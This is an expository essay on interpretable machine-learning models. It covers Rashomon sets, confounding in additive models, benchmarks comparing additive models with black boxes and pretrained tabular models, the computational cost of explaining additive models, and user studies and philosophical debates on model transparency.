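So far, most of the alternatives have made the same predictions. Models that make slightly different predictions can also be about equally accurate. Researchers call the collection of such models the Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. If $L(f)$ is the error of model $f$ and $f^*$ is the best model of the type under study, the set is

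$$\{f : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \varepsilon\}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference that the user considers unimportant. If the best additive model of house prices has an error of 0.580 and the user doesn't care about differences below 2%, every additive model with an error of up to about 0.592 belongs to the set.

The demand models A and B might both belong to such a set if the records contain few cold waves. An analyst who has only model A could tell the grid operator that each degree of cold adds 2,000 MW. With both models, the analyst could say only that the figure is probably between 500 and 2,000 MW, and that more data from unusual days would narrow that range. A curve that has the same shape in all the good models is much more likely to reflect a pattern in the data.

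It is usually impossible to list every model that fits the data about equally well, and retraining the same model explores only a small part of that set. Siems and colleagues' penalty made the importance of most features more consistent between runs, but partly because it steered every run towards the same kind of solution. Brusaferri and colleagues advise forecasters to keep several candidate models instead of relying on one, even though their own training runs gave similar curves. They also want market experts to help choose the features.

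### Effects in the model and causes in the world

The curves of models A and B are both faithful to their models, but they disagree about the effect of an extra degree of cold. At most one of them can be right about that effect, so a curve can be faithful to its model and still be wrong about the world.

Even a unique curve can be wrong about causes. Suppose that each degree of cold really adds 1,500 MW of heating and each hour less of daylight adds 1,000 MW of lighting. The model has no feature for daylight, and in the records each degree of cold goes with half an hour less of it. If temperature has a true effect $b$, the missing feature has an effect $c$, and the missing feature changes by $d$ for each degree, a linear model will find

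$$b + c\,d = 1{,}500 + 1{,}000 \times 0.5 = 2{,}000 \text{ MW per degree}$$

With enough data, every training run will produce this number. It is the right one for forecasting ordinary days with this model, because cold days are usually darker. But a sudden cold wave doesn't shorten the day, so it will add only 1,500 MW per degree. The pneumonia model's term for asthma was similarly misleading, because it included the effect of the intensive care that asthma patients received.

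Adding daylight would help the model avoid mixing up causes, but it would also increase concurvity, because daylight, temperature and month vary together. The data may then be unable to separate their effects. An experiment can avoid this problem. For instance, if a utility changes the heating controls in randomly chosen homes, daylight is the same on average in those homes and the others.

### Checks for a reader

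A reader with the data and the program can check how far to trust a displayed part. The simplest way is to retrain the model several times on records drawn at random with replacement, and plot the resulting curves together. For demand data, it is better to draw whole weeks than single hours, because neighbouring hours are so similar that the samples would hardly differ. For engine data, it is better to draw whole engines. Changing the random starting values as well will show how much the training program contributes to the differences.

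Concurvity is also worth measuring, but the average correlation $R$ can miss it. Suppose a model has ten independent features with equal spread and an eleventh that is their sum, and all its curves are straight lines. The eleventh is perfectly predictable from the others, but its correlation with each of them is only 0.32, and $R$ is about 0.06. A more reliable check is to predict each curve's output from functions of all the other features. If those functions explain nearly all of its variation, the data give little basis for separating that curve from the rest.

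Anyone who publishes effects from a model with pair terms should state the convention and weights used to calculate them. A reader who has the full model can then purify it with different weights and check whether any important effect changes sign.

If a model contains an unrestricted network, the reader should compare the coefficients of its readable terms with those obtained by fitting the terms without the network and by orthogonalizing the full model. A coefficient that stays roughly the same in all three versions does not depend much on how fitting divided the effects between the readable terms and the network. Kraus and Feuerriegel fitted the readable terms without the network in the first stage of their two-stage experiment, but they report only the error of the complete forecast. Their code is public, so an engineer could repeat that stage and compare its 21 sensor coefficients with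 the published ones.

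## Do interpretable models predict less accurately?

An unrestricted model can reproduce any additive model by leaving out interactions between inputs, so with unlimited data and perfect training it would never be less accurate. Real data are limited, though, and a flexible model may fit noise, so a restriction can also improve predictions. Only experiments can determine whether this benefit outweighs the accuracy lost by excluding interactions.

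### Rudin's case against the trade-off

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. The claim concerns structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of patients' ages and blood pressures. Once such data is properly prepared, Rudin argues, neural networks and boosted trees often do no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, a 2020 paper, cites an older finding by the statistician David Hand that simple models often achieved more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a well-known collection of datasets.

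Rudin's main example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The data included free-text trouble tickets, records of cables going back to the 1890s and reports from a new programme of manhole inspections. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. The researchers gained much more by interpreting the results and reworking the data, because this exposed errors in the records and false assumptions about how the records were produced. Their most accurate models were sparse and used meaningful features that they had constructed during this process.

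This is good evidence that readable models can help people improve their data, but weaker evidence about the models' own accuracy, since anyone could have trained a black box on the corrected data too. Rudin also gives no figure for the improvement.

A 2018 credit-scoring competition provides a more direct comparison. The company FICO asked entrants to build a black box and explain it afterwards. Rudin and colleagues instead entered an additive model, which won a prize, and Rudin reports that interpretable models did as well as black boxes on these data. Rudin also points out that the three-rule model of rearrests is about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. But experts designed COMPAS by hand, so this result is only weak evidence about neural networks.

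Rudin attributes such ties to a large Rashomon set, the set of models with close to the best accuracy. If noisy data allow many different models into this set, there is a good chance that at least one is readable, and the designer can choose it. A readable model is not guaranteed, however. If the data contain little noise and strong interactions, every model in the set may need those interactions.

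Many people know the supposed trade-off from a chart that DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, published in 2016 when it invited proposals for explainable AI. The chart places types of model along a curve on which the more accurate ones are less explainable. Rudin objects that the chart isn't based on data and that its axes have no units. It also seems to assume a fixed dataset, whereas analysts normally improve their data after seeing the first results. It is unclear which algorithms a real version would compare, and using a decision-tree method from 1984 and a neural network from 2018 would be unfair to interpretable models. Because of these problems, the chart is not evidence of a trade-off, but one could still exist.

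Rudin also suspects that published comparisons exaggerate the differences. Journals and conferences often reject papers that report small gains, which encourages researchers to tune their own method more carefully than the methods they compare it with. Comparisons by people who did not invent the methods are therefore especially useful.

### Additive models against black boxes

*GAM(E) Changer or Not?* (Zschech et al., 2022) compared five additive or nearly additive methods with four black boxes and two simple models. The methods ran at their default or recommended settings on 12 datasets with 205 to 103,904 rows. A black box did best on eight datasets and an additive method on five, counting ties for both.

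The strongest additive method overall was the explainable boosting machine (EBM), a program based on Lou and colleagues' boosted curves and pair terms. Despite its name, it produces interpretable models in the sense used here. The table gives its errors on the five datasets that required predicting a number.

| Task | Rows | Linear model | EBM | Best black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car prices | 205 | 0.090 | 0.083 | 0.093 |
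| Student grades | 649 | 0.731 | 0.730 | 0.712 |
| Violent crime | 1,994 | 0.312 | 0.311 | 0.319 |
| Bicycle hire | 17,379 | 0.499 | 0.060 | 0.041 |
| House prices in California | 20,640 | 0.352 | 0.181 | 0.163 |

Zschech and colleagues call the differences marginal because the largest, for bicycle hire, is only 0.019. But the higher error there, 0.060, is 46% more than the lower one, 0.041. The study labels these figures root mean squared errors, though they look like mean squared errors on a scale where always guessing the average gives an error of 1. If they were root mean squared errors, the linear model would explain 88% of the variation in house prices, and linear models usually explain about 60% on these data. Taking square roots reduces the gap for bicycle hire to 21%, which is still substantial.

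In the seven classification tasks, the largest gap was 0.012 on a score with a maximum of 1. The gap for airline passengers' satisfaction depends on ExNN, a method that mixes all the features before applying its curves. Zschech and colleagues themselves find its output hard to interpret when there are many features. With EBM instead, that gap is 0.018. For FICO's credit data, the best additive method scored 0.728 and the best black box 0.722, which agrees with Rudin's account of the competition.

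The amount of data also seems to matter. XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, beat EBM on all five datasets with more than 15,000 rows, but EBM won on five of the seven smaller ones. XGBoost might have done better on the small datasets with tuning, since its default settings can overfit. Tuning might also have helped neural additive models, which overfitted so badly that they had the highest error or lowest score on most of the datasets.

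Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) addressed the tuning problem in a larger study, *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*. They compared seven additive methods with seven common alternatives on 20 datasets, using 68,500 runs to search for good settings, or about 245 for each method on each dataset. They conclude that there is "no strict trade-off" for tabular data. Mathias Kraus co-wrote both this study and the engine study.

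"No strict trade-off" means that the more readable model is sometimes more accurate. It may still be less accurate on average, and an analyst with one dataset needs to know the gap on that dataset. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) has similar results and a similar limitation. On ten classification datasets, EBM was among the three best methods, and the four best additive methods differed by less than 0.2% on average. But the study limited XGBoost to trees three levels deep, each of which can combine at most three features, so XGBoost had little chance to benefit from more complicated interactions.

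Accuracy also depends on which interpretable method is used. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi et al., 2026) tested 16 such methods on 216 datasets. For predicting numbers, EBM and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, consistently performed best. Methods that search for very short models took much longer to train. A comparison that uses a single decision tree to represent all interpretable models will therefore probably overstate how much accuracy they lose.

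### The pretrained models of 2025 and 2026

The best black boxes have improved greatly since these studies began. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, set up a public ranking that they update as new models appear. They examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51, rejecting the rest for reasons such as duplication, poor quality or unrealistic tasks. For most methods, they tried 200 random settings as well as the default, and combined the best of the resulting models.

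EBM was one of the 16 methods in the first ranking, and its developers supplied the range of settings to try. It ranked below the top four, which were two neural networks (TabM and RealMLP) and two boosted-tree programs (LightGBM and CatBoost).

Since then, pretrained models have overtaken all four. TabPFN, for example, is a large neural network trained in advance on artificial tables. A user gives it the rows with known outcomes together with the new rows, and it predicts the missing outcomes without the usual training on the user's data. The table shows results on the 51 datasets from *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report by Prior Labs, the company that develops the model. The results for the other four methods come from tuned and combined versions.

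| Method | Elo rating | Possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1866 | 7.0% |
| RealMLP | 1474 | 14.3% |
| LightGBM | 1404 | 16.4% |
| CatBoost | 1394 | 16.1% |
| XGBoost | 1352 | 17.1% |

The Elo rating, borrowed from chess, describes how often one method beats another. If the first is ahead by $d$ points, its expected chance of winning is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

so TabPFN-3.5, which is 472 points ahead of CatBoost, should win about 94% of the time. Winning often is different from winning by a lot. The last column gives the average reduction in error if a user replaced the method with the best one for each dataset. CatBoost's error could fall by 16.1% and that of TabPFN-3.5 by 7.0%, which suggests that TabPFN-3.5 makes errors roughly 10% smaller than CatBoost's.

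EBM ranked below CatBoost in 2025, so the strongest pretrained models are very probably more accurate than additive models on most of these tables. The claim that black boxes have no advantage on structured data is now harder to defend than it was in 2019. For many uses, though, a difference of 10 or 15% in the error may be acceptable if people can read the model.

The ranking also doesn't test Rudin's main argument, because Erickson and colleagues used the existing features unchanged. They note that better features could improve accuracy and change the ranking. The New York researchers made most of their gains by reworking the data.

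Pretrained models also have a smaller lead on some realistic tasks. Prior Labs used a second benchmark, BeyondArena, in which some tests require predictions about a later period, or about a hospital or country missing from the training data. An engine forecaster has the same problem, because every new engine is missing from the training data. Ordinary neural networks, tuned and combined, still did best on these tests and on very large tables. When Prior Labs left out tables with more than 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched them.

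### Simple and complex forecasters

Forecasters have had a similar dispute. In 2022, Ailing Zeng and colleagues asked *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* and compared several transformers with very simple linear models on data such as electricity use, traffic and weather. The linear models matched or beat the transformers on most of the tests. One of them, DLinear, splits the past values $x$ into a moving average $Mx$ and the rest, and applies a separate set of weights to each:

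$$\hat{y} = W_1 Mx + W_2 (x - Mx) = \bigl(W_1 M + W_2 (I - M)\bigr)\,x$$

The right-hand side shows that the whole forecast is a weighted sum of past values. A reader can multiply out the two parts and inspect a single table of weights, although the table has 32,256 entries for a forecast of 96 steps from 336 past values.

Other researchers replied that the result applied only to particular designs. Later in 2022, Yuqi Nie and colleagues built a transformer that takes in whole stretches of past data instead of single moments, and reported lower errors than DLinear on most of the same data. The original tests also covered only a few datasets and concentrated on forecasts far into the future. Still, researchers had to include simple models in their comparisons after the finding, and DLinear is sometimes still more accurate, as it was against PatchDecomp on one dataset of electrical transformer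 temperatures.

The strongest competitors are now forecasters pretrained on large collections of time series, which can forecast a new series without further training. By the end of 2025, such models led two broad public benchmarks, GIFT-Eval and fev-bench, ahead of classical methods such as exponential smoothing. Prior Labs reports that in 2026 TabPFN-3.5, a model for general tables, beat the company's previous specialised forecaster on fev-bench without any extra training on time series.

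These rankings help someone who wants the most accurate forecast, but they don't isolate how much accuracy a model loses by being readable. A pretrained model has learned from many other series, whereas exponential smoothing is fitted only to the series being forecast. To measure the effect of an additive structure, researchers have to train additive and unrestricted models on the same data. In these comparisons, the readable N-BEATS did about as well as the unrestricted version on the main benchmarks, and additive models forecast German and Belgian electricity prices slightly better than unrestricted ones. For engines, the best structured-effect network had an error 19% higher than the plain network's.

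### Why the gap varies

How much accuracy additive models lose depends largely on how strongly the features interact. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) says that they lose accuracy when interactions among many features dominate, but remain competitive on tabular data, particularly small datasets. In Koike's experiments, allowing EBM to use pairs of features halved its error for bicycle hire. This makes sense, because the effect of 8 a.m. depends on whether people are commuting that day. Pairs raised the score only from 0.928 to 0.929 for predicting incomes, and from 0.829 to 0.831 for diabetes.

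Whether an interaction is worth including also depends on the amount of data. In the earlier example of four kinds of day, an additive model was wrong by 1,000 MW on each because it left out the interaction between cold and weekends. Suppose the records contain $n$ days, equally divided among the four kinds, and that demand also varies randomly with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. Leaving out an interaction of size $c$ adds $c^2$ to the mean squared error. Estimating it from the data adds about $\sigma^2/n$, because the estimate is imprecise. Including the interaction therefore pays if

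$$n > \frac{\sigma^2}{c^2}$$

If $\sigma$ is 3,000 MW, an interaction of 1,000 MW is worth including with more than nine days of data, but one of 200 MW needs more than 225 days. A flexible model has to estimate many possible interactions, most of them weak, so it needs a lot of data before its flexibility helps. This is consistent with the 2022 benchmark, where XGBoost overtook EBM on the larger datasets.

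With more data, an additive model can also benefit from more flexible curves. On six large datasets, *NODE-GAM* (2021) reports that a neural additive model outperformed EBM by up to 7%. Part of an apparent accuracy gap between additive models and black boxes may therefore come from the method used to fit the curves.

Meaningful features reduce the accuracy gap between interpretable and black-box models because people have already extracted useful information from the raw data. A blood pressure reading, for example, summarizes a complicated physical process in one number. A photograph contains only pixels, and whether a bright pixel belongs to a bird depends on thousands of others, so no sum of separate pixel effects can represent this well. Zschech and colleagues therefore limit their conclusions to tabular data, and say that someone would first have to turn images or text into higher-level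 features.

A neural network can produce those features, as in the bird classifier. Rudin reports that such classifiers are about as accurate as the black boxes they came from, though harder to train. But they are only partly readable, so their accuracy is not evidence that a fully readable model would do as well on images.

### Average error and rare failures

All these benchmarks measure average performance on cases that the researchers held back. Some faults don't affect this average, and some improve it. The pneumonia model's asthma term probably improved it, because the held-back patients came from the same records as the training patients. A doctor who corrected the term would probably have lowered the model's score.

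The cost of such a fault depends on how the model is used. Suppose an opaque model forecasts engine life with an average error of 11 cycles and a readable one with 13 (all the figures in this example are invented). Each additional cycle of error costs the airline €2,000 per engine in badly timed maintenance, so the readable model costs €4,000 more. But the opaque model also overlooks a rare kind of wear, which leads to a failure that costs €10 million. If an engineer would have noticed this fault in the readable model and corrected it, the readable model is cheaper overall whenever the fault affects more than

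$$\frac{4{,}000}{10{,}000{,}000} = \frac{1}{2{,}500}$$

of the engines. If engineers would notice it only half the time, the fault has to affect more than one engine in 1,250. The argument for accepting a higher average error therefore depends on how often people actually find the faults.

Real examples show the danger of secret models more clearly than they show that transparency would prevent it. During the California wildfires of 2018, Google displayed air-quality ratings from BreezoMeter. Rudin recounts that the company's secret model described the air as ideal for outdoor activities when other models rated it as dangerous and people were finding ash on their cars. Outsiders could not examine the model, so nobody knows whether doing so would have revealed the error in time. Comparing its ratings with the US government's air-quality index would have been enough to show that something was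 wrong.

Better tests can also reveal some hidden faults without anyone reading the model. The medical network that relied on the word "portable" in X-ray images could lose much of its accuracy in a hospital with different equipment, and testing it on images from such a hospital would reveal this. BeyondArena uses similar tests that hold back whole hospitals or countries. But the misleading asthma term would still predict well in a new hospital that also sends its asthma patients straight to intensive care. To find that fault, someone has to look at how the model uses asthma and know how hospitals treat asthma patients.

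## Can a model be fully transparent, and should it be?

Kraus and Feuerriegel asked for "complete transparency" from an interpretable model. A more modest demand is that people can read a model's parts, such as its curves and coefficients, even if nobody can understand the whole model. Critics object that large models cannot be transparent, that transparency doesn't help the people who use a model, and that it can interfere with things they value more. Some of these objections defeat only the demand for complete transparency, while others also apply to the modest one.

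### What people and computers can work out

Lipton's objection about large linear models and deep trees is partly about the amount of arithmetic a person would have to do. At ten seconds per multiplication, a person would need almost three hours to calculate one prediction from a linear model with 1,000 features. A computer does this instantly, so one could reply that people only need to be able to ask it questions about the whole model. For example, a rejected loan applicant might ask which facts were enough to settle the decision, and a regulator might ask whether a certain feature can ever change a decision.

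In *Additive Models Explained*, Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) studied how much computation such questions require when the model is additive. Some can be answered quickly, but others belong to classes of problems with no known efficient method, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

Suppose a model approves a loan when the applicant's points add up to zero or more, and one applicant has 6 points. The worst income would lower this applicant's total by 5 points, the worst savings by 3 and the worst employment record by 3. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them guarantees the decision, whatever values the others take. Income alone is sufficient here, because the other two can lower the total by at most 6, to exactly zero. Savings and employment together are also sufficient, but they make a longer explanation.

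To find the shortest explanation, a program sorts the features by how many points each could take off the total. It releases features starting with the smallest possible loss and stops before the total could fall below zero. This works because the losses in an additive model add up. In an unrestricted model, the loss from a low income could depend on savings, so the program might have to try every combination of features.

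The program also needs the lowest point of each curve. If a feature has only a few possible values, the program can try them all, and if the curve is a spline, it can find the lowest point with calculus. A neural network with a continuous input is much harder to search, even if that is its only input, because the digits of a single number can, roughly speaking, encode the answers to many yes-or-no questions.

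The table shows which questions a computer can always answer quickly.

| Question | Any curves, short lists of values | Splines, continuous features | Neural networks, continuous features |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest sufficient set of features? | Quick | Quick | Hard |
| What is the smallest number of features whose change could alter the decision? | Quick | Quick | Hard |
| Is this feature always irrelevant to the decision? | Hard | Quick | Hard |
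| What are the SHAP values of a numerical prediction? | Quick | Quick | Hard |
| What are the SHAP values of a yes-or-no decision? | Hard, but quick with rounded points | Hard | Hard |

Telling whether a feature is irrelevant to a model's decisions is surprisingly difficult. A feature worth one point can change a decision only if the other features can bring the total to within a point of the cut-off. Thirty other yes-or-no features have about a billion combinations, and no known method can always avoid searching a large share of them.

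SHAP values are easy for numerical predictions because revealing a feature changes the expected prediction by the same amount in any order. Its share is therefore

$$\phi_i = f_i(x_i) - E[f_i(X_i)]$$

or the height of the curve at this value minus its average height. A cut-off destroys this simplicity, since savings may matter only for applicants whose income brings them close to the line. The program then has to count combinations. Rounding helps because if all contributions are whole points and every total lies between −100 and 100, the program can go through the features one at a time and count how many combinations lead to each of the 201 totals. For 30 features, that means keeping about 6,000 counts instead of listing a billion combinations.

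Bassan and colleagues place boosted trees in the same hard class as neural networks. This is surprising for single-feature curves, because each curve is flat between the trees' cut points, so a program could list its steps. For neural networks, the results describe the worst case, so a particular model may be much easier. They also concern exact answers, but an estimate is often good enough.

Even so, they count against complete transparency, though not against readable parts, because someone can see every part of a model and still have no practical way to answer a question about the whole. Bassan and colleagues also show that additive structure can make some questions about a model easier to answer. When each feature has a short list of possible values, four of the questions they studied are easier for an additive model than for an ordinary neural network. With continuous features, only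 finding the smallest sufficient set is easier.

### Guarantees for neural additive models

*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) gives a practical solution to the hard problem of finding the smallest sufficient set. Its explanations hold within a chosen distance of the case, so they cover applicants with similar figures rather than all possible applicants.

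The method relies on a verifier, a program that can prove statements such as "this network's output never falls below −2 for incomes in this range". For each feature's network, the method proposes a lower limit, uses the verifier to check it and halves the remaining interval, repeating this until it can sort the features by the loss they can cause. The networks are small and can be processed in parallel. A second search then finds how many features must stay fixed. With 23 features, this second search takes about five checks of the whole model, whereas an exhaustive search would consider more than eight million sets of features.

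Earlier methods remove features one by one until they can remove no more. In the loan example, a program that removed income first would then have to keep savings and employment. The table gives averages per explanation for the new method and the better of two earlier versions.

| Data | New method: features | New method: seconds | Earlier method: features | Earlier method: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
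| Breast cancer | 4.0 | 36 | 16.3 | 637 |
| CREDIT | 3.8 | 133 | 3.8 | 408 |
| FICO home-equity loans | 5.6 | 318 | 9.5 | 250 |

The paper reports substantial gains in size and speed, but the new method was slower on the FICO data. Five minutes per explanation is acceptable when a customer disputes a decision, but too long for a website that has to answer immediately.

The study also shows that reading curves off a plot can mislead. People usually draw the curves of a neural additive model by running each network at many points. When the researchers used 1,000 evenly spaced points instead of the verifier, they got shorter explanations in five to seven seconds, but the verifier could confirm only 31% of them for the CREDIT data and 25% for the FICO data. A curve can dip between two points without the dip appearing on the plot. A plot can include every value of a feature such as age in whole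 years, but for a continuous feature it gives only a nearly complete picture of the network.

That objection also applies to the modest claim, but only to a limited extent. Designers can avoid it by using splines or short lists of values, or they can check important conclusions with a verifier. Verifiers cannot yet handle the largest networks, and they work with time limits and small numerical tolerances.

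### Apartment prices in New York

Even if people can read a model, they may not make better decisions with it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online in the United States. Participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model.

Some participants used a model with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others used one with eight. Some saw the coefficients, and others saw only the predictions. With one exception, the researchers chose apartments for which both models gave the same prediction after rounding to the nearest $100,000. Differences in participants' behaviour therefore had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

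In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then judged twelve more. Those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw the prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions, so small, visible models are easier to simulate. But they followed the predictions no more closely than people with the hidden eight-feature model. Following them more closely would have improved their estimates, because the model's average error was smaller than theirs. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000, so it could have missed a smaller one.

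The last two apartments tested whether people would notice bad predictions. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. One invented apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, so the model valued it at $700,000 more than the same apartment with one bathroom. People who could see the coefficients corrected this prediction less than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, had the same result.

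The researchers suspected that the coefficients distracted people from the apartment itself. In the third experiment, 1,000 people first estimated all the prices without a model and revised their estimates after seeing it. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the model's prediction with

$$\frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

where $u_1$ is the first estimate, $u_2$ the revised one and $m$ the prediction. Someone who goes from $800,000 to $1 million after seeing a prediction of $1.2 million scores 0.5. Again, people with the visible two-feature model moved no further than people with the hidden eight-feature one. This time, though, seeing the coefficients did not make them worse at correcting the bad predictions.

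In the fourth experiment, some of the 800 participants saw a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Visible coefficients again made people correct the model less when there was no warning, but made no significant difference when there was one. The researchers had also considered that guessing the model's prediction first might pull people's own estimates towards it. The fourth experiment omitted that step and the effect remained, so the guessing cannot be the whole explanation.

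This objection does apply to the modest claim, because few models could be more readable than one with two coefficients. But the participants were laypeople who earned at most $2.50 and had nothing at stake. The experiments also tested only one way of using a readable model, showing it to people while they make each decision.

The researchers designed the one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms because they could see from the coefficient that the model would overvalue it, and they note that this would have been harder with a black box. By reading the model in advance, they found a fault that people missed when they saw the same coefficient next to each apartment. An airline could do the same by having engineers study a model before installing it. Mechanics would then see only the forecast, a warning about unusual engines and, if they asked for them, the coefficients. Poursabzi-Sangdeh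 and colleagues make similar suggestions and also propose that people write down their own estimate first.

### Data scientists and their charts

Data scientists are the people most likely to study a model in advance. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues observed 11 of them at a large technology company. Six worked with an additive model made of boosted curves, and five worked with boosted trees and SHAP charts. Both models used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 in 1994.

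The researchers had built common problems into the task. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, because software often fills in missing values this way. The prediction therefore rose sharply at 38.

| Problem | Noticed by, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| A model trained on data from 1994 may not work today | 10 |
| Twenty wrong predictions are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |
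| Many high earners have a false age of 38 | 4 |
| Two features contain the same information about education | 3 |
| The categories for working hours are arbitrary | 3 |
| Federal employees appear under three different names | 1 |

One participant with an additive model noticed the peak at 38 but accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The participants rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average. Like the strange heart-rate curve in the pneumonia model, the peak in the charts was a sign of a problem, but most of the data scientists didn't question it.

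In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists by Kaur and colleagues, people with the additive model read their charts more accurately than people with SHAP and found the task less tiring. For about half of the participants, the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features seemed the most important. Among these participants, those with the additive model were rightly less confident in the model than those with SHAP. These results favour additive models, although Rich Caruana, who helped to develop them, co-wrote the study. The two groups also had different charts and different underlying models, so the additive structure may not be the only reason for the results.

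Understanding was low in both groups. Only 1.9% of participants could say accurately what the vertical axis of a feature's curve or SHAP plot measured, and another 7.5% were partly right. Nearly half didn't understand the plots at all. Even so, about two thirds thought the model was ready for use. People with more experience in machine learning read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model.

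In practice, most of these readers could not read the curves. Part of the difficulty may be that the contributions were in log-odds, which few people use in daily life. A curve in megawatts or engine cycles would probably be easier to understand, but these studies didn't test that.

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at the role of experience by observing 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists as they used SHAP to explore data about Titanic passengers. The novices let the charts guide them, which helped them explore but made them more likely to rely too much on the charts. The experts started with their own hypotheses and consulted the charts selectively, which made them more critical but also more rigid.

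The novices then answered 81% of ten questions correctly and the experts 74%. With so few people and such varied scores, this difference is slightly smaller than its standard error and could easily be due to chance. Both groups rated their confidence at about 6 out of 7. Experience evidently changes how people use explanations, but experienced people can still misread them.

None of these studies tested forecasts of future events. Unlike the participants, forecasters soon learn the actual demand or sales and can compare them with what the model's parts suggested. This might teach them to read the parts better, but showing this would require the kind of comparison that Feddersen and Cleophas found missing in 2024.

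### Other ways to justify a model

Some critics think transparency is the wrong goal, even if people can achieve it and use it well. Lipton advises designers to be careful about giving up predictive power for transparency. Transparent models may win doctors' trust in the short term but delay better care in the long term, and the desire for transparency may only reflect an institution's prejudice against new methods.

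Designers often give up very little accuracy by choosing an interpretable model, though the amount depends on the data. In 2019, Rudin considered a rule that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should use a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. Lipton's warning is no objection to this rule, because following it does not reduce accuracy. The rule does not settle the harder cases, in which the black box performs better and people must weigh its average accuracy against the risk of undetected faults.

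In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) doubts that opacity is the real problem. People often want an interpretable model for the sake of something else, such as justifying decisions or preventing discrimination. If they treat interpretability as the goal, they may overlook other ways to get what they want. For instance, a bank that wants to know whether its model treats women unfairly can compare approvals and repayments for men and women without looking inside the model. Krishnan also argues that the word "interpretability" is too imprecise for anyone to say whether a particular technique provides it.

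Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, find the argument about other solutions compelling, but they don't think it is a reason to stop defining interpretability. They define interpreting as turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. A complete list of a neural network's calculations explains its output, however long the list is, although complexity makes the explanation harder to understand.

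If Krishnan is right, transparency needs a purpose, whether it is complete or limited to readable parts. Readable parts can still be best for some purposes. For the bank, comparing outcomes may well be better than reading curves, because a model that doesn't use sex can still put women at a disadvantage through other features. But a test only detects problems that someone has thought to look for, and nobody in the pneumonia project had thought to check the effect of asthma.

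*Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (London, 2019) argues that tested reliability can matter more than an explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without fully knowing why it helps. Medical theories that sounded convincing have also turned out to be wrong, so doctors have good reason to trust careful tests over plausible explanations.

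But tests of drugs and tests of models often measure different things. In a drug trial, researchers give the drug to some patients and compare their health with that of others. A model's accuracy on old records measures only how well it predicts what happened under the care patients received at the time, which is why the asthma term could be accurate and still dangerous. To match the evidence for a drug, a hospital would need a trial in which the model guides treatment. London's argument therefore supports trials much more than accuracy scores. Reading the model before the trial takes little effort and may prevent harm to the first patients.

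In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote sees opacity in medical models as a problem insofar as it could keep the models from working for new groups of patients or keep clinicians from making good decisions with them. The apartment experiments suggest that making a model readable does not automatically help people make good decisions with it.

Another complaint is that people hold machines to a stricter standard than they hold each other. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suggest that this may be because people overestimate how transparent human decisions are. Lipton had made a similar point about the reasons doctors give for a diagnosis. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, therefore defends understandable but incomplete explanations of neural networks.

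This is a good argument against complete transparency, since no human expert could be completely transparent. The argument is weaker against readable parts, which resemble what people already expect of experts. A judge, for example, has to state the main considerations so that a higher court can examine them.

There are also reasons to require a machine to be more transparent than a person. A designer can choose an additive model, often with little loss of accuracy, but nobody can redesign a judge's brain. A fault in a risk score also affects every court that uses it, whereas a prejudiced judge affects the cases in one courtroom. This is one reason Rudin focuses her argument for interpretable models on high-stakes decisions such as bail and parole.

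### Gaming and trade secrets

A company may have reason to keep even a simple model secret, because people who know how it works can change their data to get a better result. Lipton gives the example of American credit scores, which depend partly on how much of their available credit people use. Someone who owes $4,000 on a $10,000 limit is using 40% of it. If the bank raises the limit to $16,000, the share falls to 25% and the score may rise, although the person is no more able to repay the debt.

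Secrecy doesn't fully prevent this, because people can learn what improves a score from experience and general advice. FICO and Experian, another credit company, even suggest guides to improving scores. Rudin argues that if people can game a model, its designers probably chose poor measures of what they wanted to know. A score that rose only when people paid off debt would reward behaviour that lenders want. But designers can't always find good measures, especially for fraud, where criminals look for gaps in the model.

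The objection is weak in much of forecasting. An engine can't manipulate its sensor readings to get a different prediction, and the weather doesn't respond to a forecast of electricity demand.

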